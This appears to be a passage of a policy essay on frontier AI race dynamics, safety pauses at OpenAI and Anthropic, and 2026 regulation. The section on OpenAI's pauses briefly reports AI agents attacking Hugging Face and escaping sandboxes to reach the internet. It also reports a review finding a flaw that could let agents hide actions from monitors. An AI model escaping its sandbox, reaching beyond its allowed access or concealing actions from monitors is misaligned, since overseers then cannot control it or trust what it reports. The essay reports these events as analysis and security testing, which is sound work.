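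The public record supports part of this account. OpenAI said it had spent six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it. METR wrote that it had tested o3 "in a relatively short time" and with only simple scaffolding, so the model might be capable of more than the results showed. The claims about the launch party and about what testers would have found with more time rest on the newspapers' sources.

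A shorter testing period can still include as much testing, because computers can now run in an afternoon tests that once took people weeks. But automation helps much less with expert red teaming, human trials and finding better ways to elicit a model's abilities. A week is enough for an automated comparison with an older model, but probably not for the detailed tests of an attacker's bottlenecks that the Frontier Model Forum describes.

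Developers waited longer before the wider release of some 2026 models. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra 27 days after announcing that the model might have Critical cyber capabilities. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a personal newsletter, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back Mythos from February to June and had probably given up much of a lead of several months. These dates don't show how many days outside testers had with the final version. Both models' hacking skills had also already alarmed their developers, and a less worrying model may get much less time.

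### Written policies and the behaviour of rivals

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework explicitly allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that real-world risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The company also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

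The clause has some logic, because withholding dangerous help from criminals prevents less harm if they can already get it from another model. But a second careless model can still add to the danger, for example by being cheaper or easier to use. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, told Fortune that the clause pointed to a race to the bottom.

The first condition is also hard to meet, because a company rarely knows what safeguards its rivals use. OpenAI complained in *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether other developers followed comparable standards.

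In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause training if its models' capabilities outstripped its ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic argued that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections. Semafor reported that under the new policy Anthropic would not pause unless it had a significant lead.

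The condition resembles the race model's result that the leader takes more precautions as its lead grows. It would also make a pause least likely when several companies are close together, which is when the danger is greatest in the model. Transformer headlined its article on the change "The end of voluntary pauses".

Both companies slowed some of their work within the year, which made that headline look premature. But neither company's policy had required it to wait for the others, and the others could not learn from either policy what to expect.

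### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's first pause followed its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July. The company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided job by job what could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI announced these measures on 18 August, when its largest planned training run was still on hold. That run restarted on 28 August, after the company set new safety and security requirements.

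Four days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic published a 186-page report concluding that it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the report's safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that this was a reversal, since Anthropic had usually been the more publicly cautious company. Both companies were preparing to go public. Andrew Freedman, who runs the safety nonprofit Fathom, thought OpenAI's effort was genuine and that more of its researchers would have left without a pause. He expected the length of the pause to depend on market pressure and on how hard it was to verify a model's alignment.

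In September another agent got onto the internet, and OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents attack its own research systems. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the problems and resumed training on 1 October. It reported finding no easy way for agents to reach the internet without its monitors noticing.

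This is good evidence that a short pause can be worthwhile. The attacks exposed weaknesses that remained despite the repairs made after July. One was a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression program, so the exercise also helped people outside OpenAI.

On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research published a pilot review that found several more weaknesses, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

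### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted to improve the new model's alignment and better protect its weights. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if progress was unsatisfactory by January.

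The six weeks apply only to training the next model. Anthropic's pause on the general release of new frontier models and its limits on staff use are separate measures, and Johnson quotes no end date for the pause.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic's staff used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Dozens of technical staff moved to safety and security work, and the company planned to move over 100 more, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Outsiders can't tell how much safer the fixes made the company without knowing how serious the problems were.

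Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, staff may not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable, though safety work is exempt. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, which then helps to build its own successor even faster. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

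The effect depends on how much faster the new model works. Suppose building the next model takes 100 days with the old one, and staff continue with the old one during the wait:

| Speed of research with the new model | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as fast | 50 days | 57 days | 80 days | 95 days |
| Ten times as fast | 10 days | 23 days | 64 days | 91 days |

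If the new model doubles the speed of research, the 14-day wait delays the next model by a week. If it works ten times as fast, the wait more than doubles the time to the next model. The rule therefore has little effect on today's research and much more on the runaway process it is meant to prevent. Two weeks would still give people very little time to study a model before it began building its successor.

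The exemption could weaken the rule because work that makes a model easier to train reliably may improve both its safety and its abilities, and Anthropic decides how to label it. Amodei has described the measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

### What rivals did, and what Anthropic gained

Google did not follow. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary on Amodei's essay. Google claimed that the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranked first on an index of coding agents. In September, Google's Logan Kilpatrick had said the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. The releases show why a company that waits may worry about losing customers, though they are not evidence that Google tested carelessly.

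Anthropic kept releasing products as well. The newsletter Tech Trenches lists the releases of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei first called for a slower pace, and of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Anthropic's shares began trading ten days later. The newsletter also found that the company had described the training delay as a business risk in its share prospectus, filed on 26 October. Amodei presented the delay as an example for the industry only after the shares were on sale.

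The prospectus makes the delay more credible, because a company that misleads investors can face legal action. But nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original training date, and no outsider can confirm when the work is good enough for training to begin.

Anthropic's shares closed up 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Investors don't appear to have punished the company for being slow, but a stock index was adding it that day, which forced some funds to buy. It is therefore unclear how much of the rise came from the announcement.

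Amodei argues that competition can also reward caution. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and finds that rivals then take an interest in those practices. He calls this a "race to the top". Mowshowitz agrees that the effect is real but points out that it works well only if Anthropic stays near the front, which encourages others to race on capability too.

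### What the law requires before release

In the opening example, a company will earn more by waiting, whatever its rival does, if a common rule fines it more than $30 million for releasing without the extra month of testing. If the authorities catch only half of the companies that break the rule, the fine has to exceed $60 million. The rule also has to cover both companies, or the one outside it will take the other's customers.

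Governments already regulate frontier models, though mostly through disclosure. The main rules as of December 2026 are:

| Rule | What the developer must do before or at release | Who enforces it, and how |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Test the model, including with simulated attacks; assess and reduce systemic risks; secure the model | The European Commission can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can restrict or withdraw a model |
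| EU Code of Practice | Write a safety framework and report to the EU's AI Office why the model's risks are acceptable | Voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the Act |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and, for each new model, a summary of its risk assessments and any outside testing | The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and information about each new model, much as in California | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
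| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Maintain internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | No legal penalty |

The European duties in the table apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that normally includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion could face a fine of up to $600 million, which in many cases would outweigh the gain from rushing a release. Developers still assess their own models and do not need the Commission's approval before release. In 2025 Meta refused to sign the Code of Practice, and xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security.

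California's heaviest duties apply to companies with over $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. These companies must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and regularly send it summaries of the risks from internal use of their models. They can also be fined for breaking their own published frameworks. The fines make previously voluntary promises enforceable, but may also encourage companies to promise less. A developer can change its framework if it publishes the new version and explains the change, so a clause about rivals remains lawful.

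New York's legislature originally passed a stricter bill, which would have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the law closer to California's. New York still requires faster incident reporting, within 72 hours. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes the California and New York laws and Illinois's SB 315, from 2026, as transparency legislation, which requires developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report serious incidents.

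These state laws help the public and the courts find out whether a company did what it promised, which is useful after a disaster and may discourage some bad decisions before one. But none of them would make a company run a particular test or wait for permission, so a developer could obey them and still release a model on the same day it published an alarming risk assessment.

Six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House accord on 29 September. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". The accord covers the main American rivals, which no single company's policy can do, but a signatory that ignores it risks only embarrassment.

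### Five principles and shared thresholds

Amodei wants the law to go much further. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared frontier models to aircraft and proposed that qualified outsiders test them for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. A government could then block the release of a dangerous model. By November he wanted regulators to be able to block training and internal use as well.

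Diario TI summarises Amodei's five principles. Frontier companies would assess risks whenever they began training a new model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models. Every frontier company would have to accept embedded evaluators. Companies would have to wait before using new models to work on their successors. An agency would set capability thresholds that a developer could not cross without matching improvements in safety. Amodei has not proposed figures for those thresholds.

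He prefers thresholds to a cap on computing power because they reward a company for improving its safeguards. A cap would slow a careful developer as much as a careless one. But it would be easier to enforce, since an inspector can count chips more reliably than judge whether a safeguard is adequate.

OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day. It would make developers justify their safeguards at each threshold and would also limit how far AI may exceed human abilities. The limits could rise as safeguards and human capabilities improve. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces the proposal to an essay that Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had published eight days earlier.

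OpenAI favours basing its thresholds on perplexity alongside other evaluations. Perplexity is easy to measure and hard to mistake for a marketing claim. But companies would have to test their models on the same text in the same way, and keep that text out of their training data. Reinforcement learning can also make a model much better at hacking without improving its predictions, so a threshold based on perplexity alone would miss some of the most dangerous gains.

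OpenAI published its own perplexity results over time to help establish a common measure, although they were commercially sensitive. The race model suggests that publishing such results could backfire, because a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to hurry. But companies cannot enforce an agreement to slow down unless they know whether the others are keeping to it. They therefore need to share evidence about both safeguards and capabilities, and to penalize any company that breaks the agreement.

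Companies may need the government's help to coordinate. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei warned that some forms of coordination between companies would be legally difficult. Competition law generally stops rivals from agreeing to hold back products, since such agreements usually harm customers. A regulator that sets the same waiting period for everyone avoids that problem.

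OpenAI has also asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring monitoring for serious incidents during training and testing, and better cybersecurity throughout a model's development. After the events of July, these requirements would fill an obvious gap.

### Capture, foreign rivals and tests without force

Critics suspect that large companies want rules that keep smaller ones out. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video company Argil, who argues that only developers with many lawyers could meet the requirements, and that Amodei has no plan for controlling the officials who would enforce them. The risk that large companies will shape the rules in their own favor, known as regulatory capture, is real, because established companies know the technology better than the officials do and will help write the details.

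Parts of Amodei's proposal are hard to explain as self-interest. He would exempt smaller companies, let states pass stricter laws and keep developers liable for harm even when they followed the rules. He would also limit the power to block a release to four named risks and include protection against political favouritism. But a small company that grew into a serious competitor would face costs that Anthropic had already learned to manage, so the details deserve suspicion whoever proposes them.

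Foreign competition is the harder objection. Amodei thinks American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If a 90-day wait delayed each new model by 45 days, as in the example where research doubles in speed, American companies releasing two models a year would lose about three months in that year. That is half of a six-month lead, if Chinese developers did not slow down too. They might slow down, because some of their progress comes from studying American models. Amodei would also protect the lead by restricting chip exports and remote access to data centres.

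*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the claim, made by supporters of racing, that countries face the same prisoner's dilemma as companies. It argues that the benefits of winning may be smaller than they appear, that haste raises the risk of catastrophe for the winner too, and that when one country races, its opponent becomes more likely to race. Inspections could help if the problem is trust, meaning that each side would prefer a slower pace as long as the other kept to it, but they wouldn't help if either side would cheat anyway.

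Many governments aren't ready to check AI models or what companies say about them. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for controlling how companies deploy AI or for reporting incidents and near misses. Most had done better at setting up institutions than at acquiring the technical skill to test models or verify what companies told them.

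A law can also require tests without attaching any consequences to the results. Mowshowitz points out that the leading developers already test their models and invite outsiders to test them, so merely requiring tests would change little. He asks who would audit the results and decide whether they were good enough. He notes that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance document for SB 53 while keeping its own safety policy, and he expects companies to do the same with future laws if they have to. Giving an agency the power to block releases, as Amodei proposes, would answer part of this objection if the agency had the staff to understand the evidence and was willing to use the power against a popular product.
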